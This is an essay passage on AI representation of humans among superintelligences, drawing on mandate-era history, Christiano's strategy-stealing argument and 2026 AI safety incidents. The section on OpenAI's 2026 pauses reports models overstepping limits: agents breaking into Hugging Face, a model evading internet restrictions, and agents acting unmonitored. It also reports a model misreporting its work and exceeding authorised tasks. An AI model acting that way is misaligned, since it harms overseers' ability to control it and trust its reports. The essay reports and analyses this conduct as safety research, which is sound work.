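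The rule requires that stronger beings could exist. Nick Bostrom argues in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that a "cosmic host" of far more powerful beings probably does exist, partly because there are several ways it could, for example if we live in a simulation. But powerful beings might not follow the rule. If everyone expects the strong to exploit the weak, nobody gains by sparing them, so universal selfishness is stable too. Generous civilizations also might not prevail, since one that seized everything it could might be stronger by the time it met one that hadn't. And humans might fare badly under the rule, given how they treat other animals.

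A superintelligence could also become confident that nothing stronger will ever reach it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that powerful civilizations address this by simulating whole worlds and removing the evidence of their own existence, even from the simulated mathematics and logic. A superintelligence that believed itself supreme in such a simulation and still treated the weak kindly would receive resources in the real world. Critics doubt that anyone could fool every part of a superintelligence, or that a civilization that had already solved alignment would bother to run such tests.

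Hidden judges might also reward something else, such as ruthless efficiency or building giant gold obelisks. The smaller the chance of judgement the insurance relies on, the harder it is to rule out equally unlikely judges who want the opposite. A superintelligence that has no idea what its judges would reward has no reason to spare humans to please those judges.

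## Mandates, trust territories and protectorates as precedents

Strong powers have often decided the future of weaker peoples while claiming to act on their behalf. After the First World War, the victors built a legal system on this claim. They shared out Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire as *mandates*, territories to be governed in trust for their inhabitants under the supervision of the League of Nations. Under the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, the well-being of these peoples was "a sacred trust of civilisation". The United Nations later replaced most of the remaining mandates with *trust territories*. A *protectorate* was an older and looser arrangement, in which local rulers kept some of their powers under a foreign government's protection.

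Nauru was a mandate and then a trust territory, South West Africa (now Namibia) was a mandate, and Bechuanaland (now Botswana) was a protectorate. None of their peoples could have won a war against the governments deciding their future. Humans would be in a similar position among superintelligences.

### Nauru's trustee and its phosphate

Nauru is a small Pacific island that had large deposits of phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. In July 1919, more than a year before the League conferred the mandate, Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed on how to share the phosphate. They gave the deposits to three British Phosphate Commissioners, one appointed by each government, who were to supply the three countries at a price that roughly covered costs. Those costs included the island's administration and the repayment, with interest, of the £3.5 million that the governments had spent to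 buy out the previous mining company. The buyers therefore set the price, and every reduction left less for the islanders.

The mandate for Nauru formally belonged to the British Crown. But the International Court of Justice noted in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992) that Australia had always appointed the island's Administrator, who took instructions from the Australian government.

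In *Nauru* (1970), the historian Nancy Viviani reports that the Commissioners shipped 182,170 tons of phosphate in 1922, valued at £823,045. The Nauruans received £2,277 in royalties that year, less than 0.3 percent of that value. A third of the royalties went into a community fund and the rest to landowners.

Even this was an improvement. The Nauruans didn't know what the phosphate was worth until General Griffiths, who became Administrator in 1921, told them and demanded a higher royalty on their behalf. He walked around the phosphate fields on Sunday mornings to check that the mining was orderly, and in 1925 he tried to limit its depth to 20 feet so that the land would be easier to restore. According to Nauru's later written pleading to the International Court of Justice, which puts one side's case, the Commissioners objected and the Australian government refused to confirm the limit.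 In 1927, under a new Administrator, the Commissioners gained the right to mine to any depth. Griffiths seems to have represented the Nauruans fairly loyally, but other people had the power to overrule him.

The landowners did bargain over royalties. Papers Past's *Nauru Island*, a 1926 newspaper report, describes their request for one shilling (12 pence) on every ton dug up. The following year they got seven and a half pence on every ton exported, including payments into two trust funds. The landowner received only four pence of this directly.

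Yet the Nauruans often praised their trustee. In 1918 their chiefs asked for Australia to rule the island forever, and in 1927 they called Australian rule a "godsend". They had some reason to, since the administration made school attendance compulsory, brought leprosy under control and greatly reduced infant deaths by treating a vitamin deficiency. But Australia could do all this without giving up cheap phosphate, so its record on health and schooling was a poor guide to how it would act when its interests conflicted with the islanders'. An AI representative's record in small disputes might likewise be a poor guide to how it would act when its interests conflicted with humanity's.

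### What the overseers could find out

The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts, read each trustee's annual report, questioned its official representative and advised the League's Council. It had no power to visit a territory or give orders. Inhabitants could send it petitions, but even complaints about the government that ruled them had to go through that government, which added its own comments.

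The Commission nonetheless saw the main danger quickly, fearing in 1922 that Nauru's great wealth and small population might tempt the three governments to put mining before the people's interests. According to Papers Past's *Nauru Administration*, a news report from that year, the Australian government replied that it was not exploiting anyone and pointed to higher royalties, but it also mentioned that phosphate had become nearly 30 shillings a ton cheaper in Australia. A critic would have seen the lower price as support for the Commission's fear.

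In 1923 the Permanent Mandates Commission declared that a trustee shouldn't run a state business in a mandate and put the profits into its own budget. But the British Phosphate Commissioners sold Nauru's phosphate at cost, so most of the benefit went to Australian farmers as cheap fertiliser and never appeared as profit in any budget.

The Commission also asked what the islanders would live on when the phosphate ran out. In 1937 Australia's representatives said the deposits might last 300 years. They lowered their estimate to 230 or 240 years in 1938, and to 80 to 100 in 1939. A later United Nations report put the figure at about thirty years, after which Nauru would be "merely an empty shell". The estimates fell partly because mining sped up. But the Commission couldn't send anyone to measure the deposits, so it had to rely on estimates from a government that wanted the mining to continue.

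Rival powers complained too, mainly for their own reasons. The United States wanted equal commercial access for its citizens. France protested after Australia and New Zealand stopped buying phosphate from a French island in 1934. It argued that selling Nauruan phosphate at cost price amounted to a subsidy paid by Nauru, which was also a good argument for the Nauruans. A weak party can benefit from such rivalries, but a rival may stop helping once its own grievance is settled.

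Neighbouring Ocean Island provides a rough check on how much the League's oversight achieved. The same Commissioners mined it, but it was an ordinary British colony, and its people, the Banabans, had no outside body to appeal to. Viviani finds that in the early 1920s they still received more money for their land than the Nauruans did. They had won better terms in 1913, after intense complaints about their payments. The islands differed in population and output, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the League's supervision raised what Nauruans were paid.

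The UN Charter strengthened the system in 1945. Inhabitants of trust territories could petition the UN directly. The UN's Trusteeship Council could send missions to visit, but it had to agree the dates with the trustee. Governments that ran trust territories also held half of the Council's seats. The Charter made self-government or independence an explicit aim, which the Covenant had not done for territories like Nauru.

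The visits uncovered more information, but according to Nauru's pleading to the International Court of Justice, the Commissioners never released their accounts, despite the Council's repeated requests. Better access didn't always help. In 1965 the islanders' local council gave a visiting mission a memorandum asking for the full restoration of the mined land. The mission replied that its members weren't experts and made no recommendation. Human inspectors of a superintelligent representative would similarly lack the expertise to judge its work.

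### How Nauru obtained a settlement

By then the Nauruans had begun to speak for themselves. Their elected Local Government Council, led by Head Chief Hammer DeRoburt, negotiated with the three governments from 1965 to 1967. Under the resulting agreement, the Nauruans would buy the mining business and receive the net proceeds of phosphate sales from July 1967. They gained much more from these negotiations than from decades of League supervision, although the end of empires elsewhere must have helped.

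The two sides didn't agree on who should restore the land mined before that date. In 1966 the Nauruans cited an estimate that restoration would cost 91 million Australian dollars and asked the three governments to pay. The governments proposed writing into the agreement that its financial terms already covered restoration. In May 1967 the governments asked whether the Nauruans would press their claim whatever the financial terms, and it became clear that the Nauruans would. DeRoburt put the disagreement on record at the UN two months before Nauru became independent in January 1968.

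Keeping the claim open mattered later, when Nauru sued Australia in 1989 after Australia had rejected the claim in 1969 and 1984. Nauru could sue because it had become a state and both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, Australia in 1975 and Nauru in 1988. Its people couldn't have brought the case while Nauru was a trust territory.

Australia argued that the Nauruans had given up the claim in 1967 and that the end of the trusteeship had cancelled any remaining duty. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1992. It found no clear waiver and noted that everyone involved in ending the trusteeship had known about the dispute. The court refused to hear a later claim to the Commissioners' overseas assets. It had not yet considered whether Australia had broken its duties as trustee.

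They never did, because Australia settled in August 1993. The Independent reported an offer of 107 million Australian dollars. Under PacLII's *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), Australia would pay 50 million of this in yearly instalments over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. Britain paid Australia £5.74 million without accepting liability, and the settlement released Britain from Nauru's claims, according to the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1994).

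The sum was larger than the 1966 estimate, but a dollar was worth far less by 1993, and the money came too late for landowners who had died in the meantime. Still, Australia conceded more in four years under the threat of a ruling on the merits than it had in twenty years of requests.

### Who could enforce the trust over South West Africa?

South Africa governed South West Africa under a League of Nations mandate from 1920. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa wanted to annex the territory and refused to turn it into a trust territory. With the League gone, it wasn't clear that anyone could still hold South Africa to its promises.

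The International Court of Justice's 1950 advisory opinion, *International Status of South West Africa*, held that South Africa's mandate over the territory had survived the League of Nations. South Africa still had to report on its conduct and forward the inhabitants' petitions, now to the UN General Assembly, and it couldn't change the territory's status alone. But the Court also held that South Africa had no legal duty to place the territory under trusteeship. The opinion wasn't binding, and South Africa didn't accept the General Assembly's supervision.

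Only states can be parties to cases before the Court, so neither the inhabitants nor the General Assembly could sue. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa over its treatment of the inhabitants, including its policy of apartheid. They relied on a clause that let League members take "any dispute whatever" about the mandate's terms to court. In 1962 the judges decided by eight votes to seven that they could hear the case.

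Four years later, after changes on the bench, the judges split seven to seven and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The Court dismissed the case because Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right of their own at stake. On its reading, a member could sue over its own particular interests, such as the freedom of its missionaries to work in the territory, but South Africa owed its duties toward the inhabitants to the League as a whole. A member suing over those duties would be acting as a kind of public prosecutor, a role the Court thought did not exist in international law. The dissenting judges thought "any dispute whatever" should be read literally.

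After the 1966 judgment, South Africa still owed duties that no one could enforce in court. The League no longer existed, its former members had no standing, the UN couldn't sue, and the inhabitants weren't a state. Humans could end up in a similar position if a treaty among superintelligences protected them but only the signatories acting together could complain of a breach. Humans would lose that protection if the signatories merged, fell out or lost interest. A representative negotiating such a treaty should therefore ask for the right to enforce it without the signatories' help, and for a named successor in case the representative is destroyed.

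The General Assembly declared the mandate at an end a few months after the judgment. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that it must withdraw. The Court also said that the people of a mandate had "interests of their own", a phrase it repeated in the Nauru case. South Africa stayed anyway. Namibia became independent only in 1990, after a long guerrilla war and a regional settlement that also provided for Cuban troops to leave neighbouring Angola. The 1971 opinion gave other governments a reason to put pressure on South Africa, but it was not enough without that pressure.

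### Three rulers in London

The most successful of these representatives had no support from an international body. In 1894 the British government promised to hand the Bechuanaland Protectorate to the British South Africa Company, the private company through which the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes ruled Rhodesia. Khama, the ruler of the Bangwato people, objected. *Khama and Jameson*, by the historian Neil Parsons, describes how Khama and 135 others addressed a petition to Joseph Chamberlain, the new minister for the colonies, in June 1895. A British official close to Rhodes delayed it for a month.

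Khama decided to go in person with two other rulers, Sebele of the Bakwena and Bathoen of the Bangwaketse. Rhodes and the senior British official at the Cape tried to stop them. Rhodes's deputy, Leander Jameson, had already pressed Khama to withdraw his objections publicly, and *The Times* carried claims that he had done so. When a reporter in England asked whether Rhodes's verbal assurances satisfied him, Khama replied that they "would be worth nothing if they are not placed on record".

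Chamberlain had planned a short courtesy call but listened for about two hours, according to *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 24)*, part of the Botswana newspaper Mmegi's series on the country's history. He apparently hoped the rulers would come to terms with the Company during his six-week holiday. They spent that time touring Britain, speaking in chapels and at civic receptions, including one in Birmingham, Chamberlain's political base.

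Parsons argues that the three rulers succeeded mainly because they bypassed the colonial officials who favoured Rhodes and appealed to people Chamberlain needed. Khama, a Christian who had banned alcohol, warned that the Company would fill his country with liquor shops. This appealed to Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, whose votes Chamberlain had put at risk by abandoning his earlier radical politics. Chamberlain could easily please these voters by making a concession to the rulers.

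The rulers also benefited from Rhodes's hurry, because they could delay him even though they couldn't defeat him. He wanted land along the border of the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic, as a base for an armed raid. By early October he was willing to settle for a narrow strip, officially for a railway. The rulers delayed him further by refusing to give even that to the Company and agreeing to surrender it only to the British government.

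In November Chamberlain let the three rulers keep their own lands under British protection, but the rest of the Protectorate was still meant for Rhodes. Then Jameson's raid on the Transvaal failed, and in 1896 Britain denied the Company the whole Protectorate. Parsons argues that this was a convenient way to punish Rhodes, because the public remembered the rulers' visit and because it spared Chamberlain from cancelling the Company's charter. Most of the rulers' success therefore depended on their opponent's blunder, though without their visit Chamberlain might have chosen another penalty.

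Besele, a prince of the Barolong, was also in England that month, but he came too late. The British had already approved the annexation of one Barolong territory and the Company's takeover of another. Mmegi reports that Besele met closed doors and public indifference, and he sailed home on 28 September. An AI representative that arrived after its counterparts had reached an agreement might get the same reception, however good its arguments were.

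The three rulers also depended on a missionary who translated for them and advised them. By their second meeting with Chamberlain, he was becoming more open to a deal with Rhodes, according to Mmegi's *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 27)*. The rulers could understand the issues without him, whereas humans might need their AI representative to explain what the negotiation was about.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

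The representatives differed greatly in what they wanted and in whether anyone could replace them.

| People | Representative | Its own interest | How the people could remove it | Main leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauruans under the mandate | Australian Administrator | Pleasing a government that wanted cheap fertiliser | They couldn't | Publicity at the League |
| Nauruans from 1951 | Elected local council | Its members lived on the island | Elections | The UN's aim of independence, later the Court |
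| South West Africans | South Africa as trustee, Ethiopia and Liberia in court | Annexation for South Africa, ending apartheid for the other two | They couldn't remove any of them | Legal opinions and outside pressure |
| Three peoples of Bechuanaland | Their own rulers | Keeping land and authority | No vote, though a ruler could lose followers to rivals | British voters and Rhodes's haste |

The representatives who did best had to live with what they negotiated. Khama wanted to keep his authority and would have lost it if his people lost their land, so he shared their interest in keeping the land. An AI representative wouldn't automatically share the fate of the humans it spoke for. It might survive a treaty that killed them, so its designers would have to give it the concern for its people that Khama already had.

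The trustees are a poorer model, because Australia and South Africa were among the stronger parties. Australia's farms needed phosphate before Australia had any duty to the Nauruans. An AI that humans built to represent them needn't have a competing interest of this kind. But a trustee's strength was also useful, since Australia could deal with other governments as an equal and had money to pay when Nauru sued. Humans would have to give their AI representative that kind of strength and then trust it to use that strength on their behalf.

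In principle, humans would have more control over their AI representative than the Nauruans had over their trustee, Australia, because they would choose how to train it and could reject a version they disliked. In practice, they might understand it less well than the Nauruans understood Australia. Anyone on Nauru could see the ships leaving with phosphate and guess what Australia wanted, but an AI system's aims could be much harder to detect.

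The largest difference is that all the parties in these cases were human. Griffiths could come to sympathise with the Nauruans by living among them. Khama could appeal to Christian principles that his listeners already claimed to hold, and embarrass them if they didn't act accordingly. Over the following decades, many citizens of the ruling countries came to think that empire was wrong. A staple-making superintelligence might understand such appeals and be unmoved, and it would have no voters whom a representative could turn against it.

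Finally, strong powers that mistreated the peoples under their control usually left them alive. Nauru could recover some of its losses in 1993 because Nauruans were still alive to bring the case, but nobody would be left to reopen a bargain that led to human extinction.

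## Keeping pace with unaligned systems

The Nauruans were the weaker party from the start, whereas humans would begin with nearly all of the world's land, factories and computers. If humans could keep their share while unaligned AI systems grew, their representative would have a lot to offer in any negotiation.

Christiano (2019) argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that aligned AI could keep pace with unaligned AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to humans. It seems that aligned AI can also copy most other ways of gathering resources, so humans should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

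The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be usable for many different ends because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

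### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano builds on a proof by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* considers games in which each player chooses an action, and a rule then divides a fixed total among them. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The games are symmetric, so swapping two players' actions just swaps their shares.

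With one unaligned AI and 99 human groups of the same size, the proof runs as follows:

1. Each human group adopts the AI's own policy. If the AI chooses at random, each group uses the same probabilities but makes its own draw.
2. All hundred groups are now in the same position, so each gets the same share on average.
3. The shares add up to 1, so each group gets a hundredth and the humans together get 99 hundredths.

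For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total on average, even without knowing the hidden fact. If the AI is better at guessing where the most energy lies, its policy reflects that guess, and the groups that copy the policy benefit too. The human groups also don't need to share a secret plan, which a small rival could easily spy on.

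But the coalition has to be a majority. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number from, say, 1 to 1,000, and everyone who named the most popular number splits the prize. A majority can pick a number at random and all name it. An outsider then has only a one in a thousand chance of matching it, so the minority gets almost nothing. If twenty unaligned superintelligences together held most of the world's resources, the theorem's guarantee would apply to them but not to humans.

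The guarantee can't be improved, even for a majority. One reader pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the total.

Copying is also harder in practice than in the proof. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. If an unaligned AI mines the nearest asteroid, a human group on the other side of the Sun has to work out the equivalent move. Wei Dai adds that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An aligned superintelligence might understand it, so the argument depends on aligned systems being about as capable as the unaligned ones.

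### What humans can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Six of them matter most for a representative.

| Failure | What unaligned AI could do that humans couldn't copy | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult | Put the most capable AI to work for its own goals | The most important failure |
| Human fragility | Threaten people with a plague or ruin the ecosystems they need | A real liability, but extreme defences almost certainly won't be needed |
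| Persuasion | Change what humans want, and so what their AI pursues | Could be a huge liability if people are easy to manipulate |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | Threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an equal share | No strong view, but could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Use productive methods that risk destroying the world | Not a big deal |
| Easier coordination | Combine simple goals into an explicit compromise | Probably not a big problem |

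The difficulty of alignment comes first because the other failures assume that humans have aligned AI. If every capable AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. In a milder version of the problem, humans can build aligned systems, but these are slower or more cautious than their rivals because people have to check their work.

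Human fragility makes a representative's job harder even if it is just as capable as its counterparts. It has to keep its principals alive, and it needs them to find out what they want. Christiano thinks people could be put into storage and revived later if nothing else kept them safe, though most would be very unhappy with a world where that was necessary. He also points out that AI systems depend on complex infrastructure, which could be just as easy to attack.

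Persuasion may be harder to defend against than a plague, because people would probably be more willing to isolate themselves physically than to stop communicating. A representative could screen messages for manipulation, but humans would then learn about the world mainly through their representative, which would make any manipulation by the representative harder to notice.

The bargaining failure occurs when a minority makes a threat that the majority can't make in return. If the 1 percent threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, the 99 percent can't reply in kind without threatening mainly its own property. Christiano is less worried about recklessness, because he thinks killing everyone on purpose would be much easier than doing it by accident. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong.

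A reckless competitor can also win without causing any accident. A short comment called *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* illustrates this with a game between A and B. A button gives whoever presses it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both sides. A can press it, pass or surrender. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

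| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

If B gets a turn, it presses the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 (60 percent of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so for A passing is worth 1.2 (60 percent of 2), pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders immediately. A loses because it would much rather see B win than see both sides ruined, whereas B, if it can't win, doesn't care whether A wins or both sides are ruined. Taylor's proof doesn't apply, because it requires the payoffs to add up to the same total in every outcome.

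Whether humans would be in A's position depends on what would happen to them if they lost. If B's victory meant extinction, it would be worth 0 to humans, and they would press the button themselves. A reckless superintelligence would therefore gain more from this tactic if it first promised to leave humans the Earth and they believed the promise.

Easier coordination brings back the worry about merging. Two AI systems with simple goals could write down a precise compromise. Humans who wanted to keep their options open would have no equally precise goals to combine. The unaligned 1 percent might then act as one efficient coalition while humans failed to form 99 coalitions to match it. Christiano expects humans to manage well enough by other means, such as pooling resources and dividing the proceeds, voting on how to use the resources, or holding a lottery for control. He notes that these methods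 work much better among people who trust each other.

Humans might also fall behind because they care about the present. If they started with 99 times the AI's resources but invested only a tenth of them in long-run influence, while the AI invested everything, their advantage would shrink to 9.9 to 1 and the AI would end up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humans of much of what the universe could be worth to them. In the same discussion, Christiano said the list of failures should probably include people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which some might do even if researchers understood alignment.

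Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He adds that a large majority needn't rely on copying, since it can often just stop a minority from doing something harmful. One critic accepts most of the failures he lists and concludes that the assumption is more or less totally false. They disagree mainly about how much the failures add up to, which depends heavily on whether each one sets humans back once or permanently slows their growth.

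### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose humans with aligned AI start with 99 units of resources and unaligned AI starts with 1. The humans' resources double every *a* months and the AI's double every *u* months, where *u* is smaller. The two sides are equal after *t* months, when

*t*(1/*u* − 1/*a*) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63.

If the AI takes 4 months to double, this happens after about 11 years if the humans take 5 months and after about 4.4 years if they take 8.

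| Time | AI's share if humans double every 5 months | AI's share if humans double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 3 years | 3.4% | 19% |
| 5 years | 7.5% | 65% |
| 8 years | 22% | 98% |
| 11 years | 49% | 99.9% |

These doubling times are invented, and nothing could keep growing at such rates for long. To catch up, the AI would have to grow more than nine billion times larger in the 5-month case, but only about 9,800 times larger in the 8-month case. If room for growth ran out after the AI had grown a millionfold, it would have 14 percent of all resources in the first case and 91 percent in the second. A slightly slower aligned side might therefore keep most of its lead until growth ended, but one that grew half as fast probably wouldn't.

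Gradual loss at least gives humans some warning. In the 8-month case, they would still hold more than 80 percent after three years and could use that majority to restrain the AI or to negotiate. Their representative should therefore negotiate while humans still hold a large share, even if waiting would let it learn more about its counterparts.

### Arriving after the agreement

Humans could also fail to finish an aligned representative in time. Suppose the humans in the example can't use advanced AI safely until they solve alignment, and their 99 units don't grow until then. The unaligned AI's resources still double every 4 months. If humans solve alignment after one year, the AI has 7.5 percent of all resources. If they take two years, it has 39 percent, and after about 27 months it overtakes them. Once humans have an aligned AI that grows equally fast, they can keep whatever share they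 have left.

A late representative may find that the other parties have already settled matters among themselves, as the Barolong prince Besele did in London. An agreement among superintelligences might be even harder to reopen, because each signatory would have to give up part of its share to make room for humans, and the signatories might have bound themselves not to renegotiate. Humans would also have lost the chance to play rivals off against each other.

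Humans might still get something if their representative arrived after the other systems had reached an agreement. If humans still controlled most of the world's resources, the other systems would have little to divide without them. The signatories might also foresee that humans would eventually build a representative, and set something aside for them to avoid a fight later. The danger is greatest when the agreement comes with a decisive weapon, as in the scenario where a promise protects only agents able to verify it. If humans finished their representative even a week after somebody used the weapon, it would be no use, even if it could meet the conditions.

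Dai raised timing as a reason humans might match an unaligned AI's influence and still not get what they want. This could happen through the commitment races described earlier. If other systems have already committed to certain demands, a newcomer with equal resources may have to give in or fight.

A permanent slowdown and a short delay are dangerous in different circumstances. A delay of one month hardly matters in an eleven-year competition, but it could be fatal if the other systems reach their agreement during that month. A system that is always 20 percent slower might still arrive in time to sign the agreement and then fall further behind for years.

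### What safety cost OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much today's safety work delays AI development. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work to more secure computers.

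In August OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing progress on one of its own models for such reasons. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February.

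A second pause followed on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

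OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found, but that may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

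The delay most closely connected with alignment came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint explains was between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. An AI representative would have to bargain persistently without exceeding its mandate.

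OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. Depending on the October date OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1, users waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. This delay is an imprecise measure of what OpenAI gave up for alignment, because GPT-6.2 was a different model and OpenAI might have released it in November anyway. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's underlying model and train it further, so not all of the earlier work was lost.

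In the growth example, one-off delays like these would do little harm. If the aligned side's resources doubled every 4 months but stopped growing for 25 days, the combined length of the two training pauses, they would end up about 13 percent smaller than without the pauses. The unaligned side's share would rise from 1 percent to about 1.15 percent. A delay this long could matter far more if other systems were about to reach an agreement.

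Permanent overhead is more worrying for growth. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the systems it monitored. Suppose the same overhead applied to everything an aligned side did, lengthening its doubling time from 4 months to 4.8. An unaligned side that still doubled every 4 months would catch up from 1 percent in a little over 13 years. The real effect could be smaller, because monitoring covers only part of a developer's work and may come to need less computing power. It could also be larger, because computing power isn't the only overhead.

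OpenAI seems to expect some burdens of safety work to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its new requirements slow down its releases. If every developer followed similar rules, none would fall behind the others because of them. But an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to follow those rules.

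### Why a lag between companies is only a rough guide

People often measure how far one AI company trails another by the number of months it takes to match the leader's score on a test. The same lag could be used to estimate how far an aligned system would trail an unaligned one, but that estimate could mislead. Anthropic released a new model on the day news broke that GPT-6.1 had been shelved, so a cautious company can evidently lose ground to a competitor within weeks.

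But the leading company may be ahead because it has more money, better researchers or more chips, rather than because it neglects alignment. All the leading companies also do some safety work, so this work can put one behind another only to the extent that they spend different amounts on it. An unaligned AI acting for itself might do no safety work for humans. It could still have its own alignment problem, since a staple-maker that builds a more capable successor has to make sure the successor shares its goal of making staples. If that problem is hard, it may slow the staple-maker too.

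Release dates can also mislead, because a company can appear to fall behind while its researchers continue to learn from a model it won't sell. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-6.1 Astra internally while the public was still waiting for its replacement. For a representative, the important date is when humans could safely let it negotiate, which may come long after it is able to, whereas an unaligned system could start negotiating as soon as it was able.

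Companies can also catch up by hiring each other's staff, reading published research and studying rival products. An unaligned superintelligence might keep its methods secret, in which case humans couldn't copy them and a small lag could become permanent.

A lag of a few months could become a much larger gap in capability once AI systems do most of the research. A developer three months behind has about 60 percent of the leader's capability if capabilities double every four months, but only an eighth if they double every month. A representative that far behind its counterparts might be unable to understand the agreement it is meant to join.

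## Experiments in which AI systems negotiate for people

In recent experiments, AI systems have bargained on people's behalf over coloured chips, restaurant meals and second-hand bicycles. The stakes are tiny compared with humanity's future, but the results give some idea of how much control people will hand over to an AI negotiator and what they lose when the other side has a better one.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

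In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. A player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. After nine turns, players earned a bonus based on how much value they had gained.

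Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- an *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change;
- a *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted;
- a *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

On any turn, players could also ignore the help and make their own move.

Asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44 percent of players picked the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. Yet groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. Even the delegate's advantage over having no AI is uncertain, because after a correction for testing three kinds of help,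 chance alone would produce a gain that large about one time in ten.

The model was the same each time, so the difference probably came from how people used its suggestions. Players altered 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only 30.5 percent changed their offer after hearing from the coach. But the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to reply, so people with an adviser or coach had less time to think.

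In games where the delegate was available, players who made all their own offers finished with 21.6 percent more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. The delegate's offers may have improved trading for everyone. However, players chose whether to use it, so the better bargainers may have relied on their own judgement.

These results bear on the condition that a representative stays acceptable to its principals. People preferred to keep control even where it probably left them worse off, but they didn't know this because the instructions didn't mention that the model outplayed humans. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. Similarly, humans who could only approve or reject a treaty would have fewer chances to spoil the deal than the adviser's users had.

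Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review earlier experiments with a similar pattern. In one game, players risk losing money unless the group reaches a shared target. Groups succeeded more often when people chose or programmed an agent to play for them, but most participants said they would rather play themselves, perhaps because the gains were very unequal. Han and colleagues suggest that delegation worked as a commitment, since players couldn't change course when annoyed by what others had done. This mildly supports the idea that a representative can commit, but in this game the rules of the experiment enforced the commitment. They also report that people are more likely to be dishonest when they act through an agent. A counterpart that knew this would have another reason to check what humans had told their representative to do.

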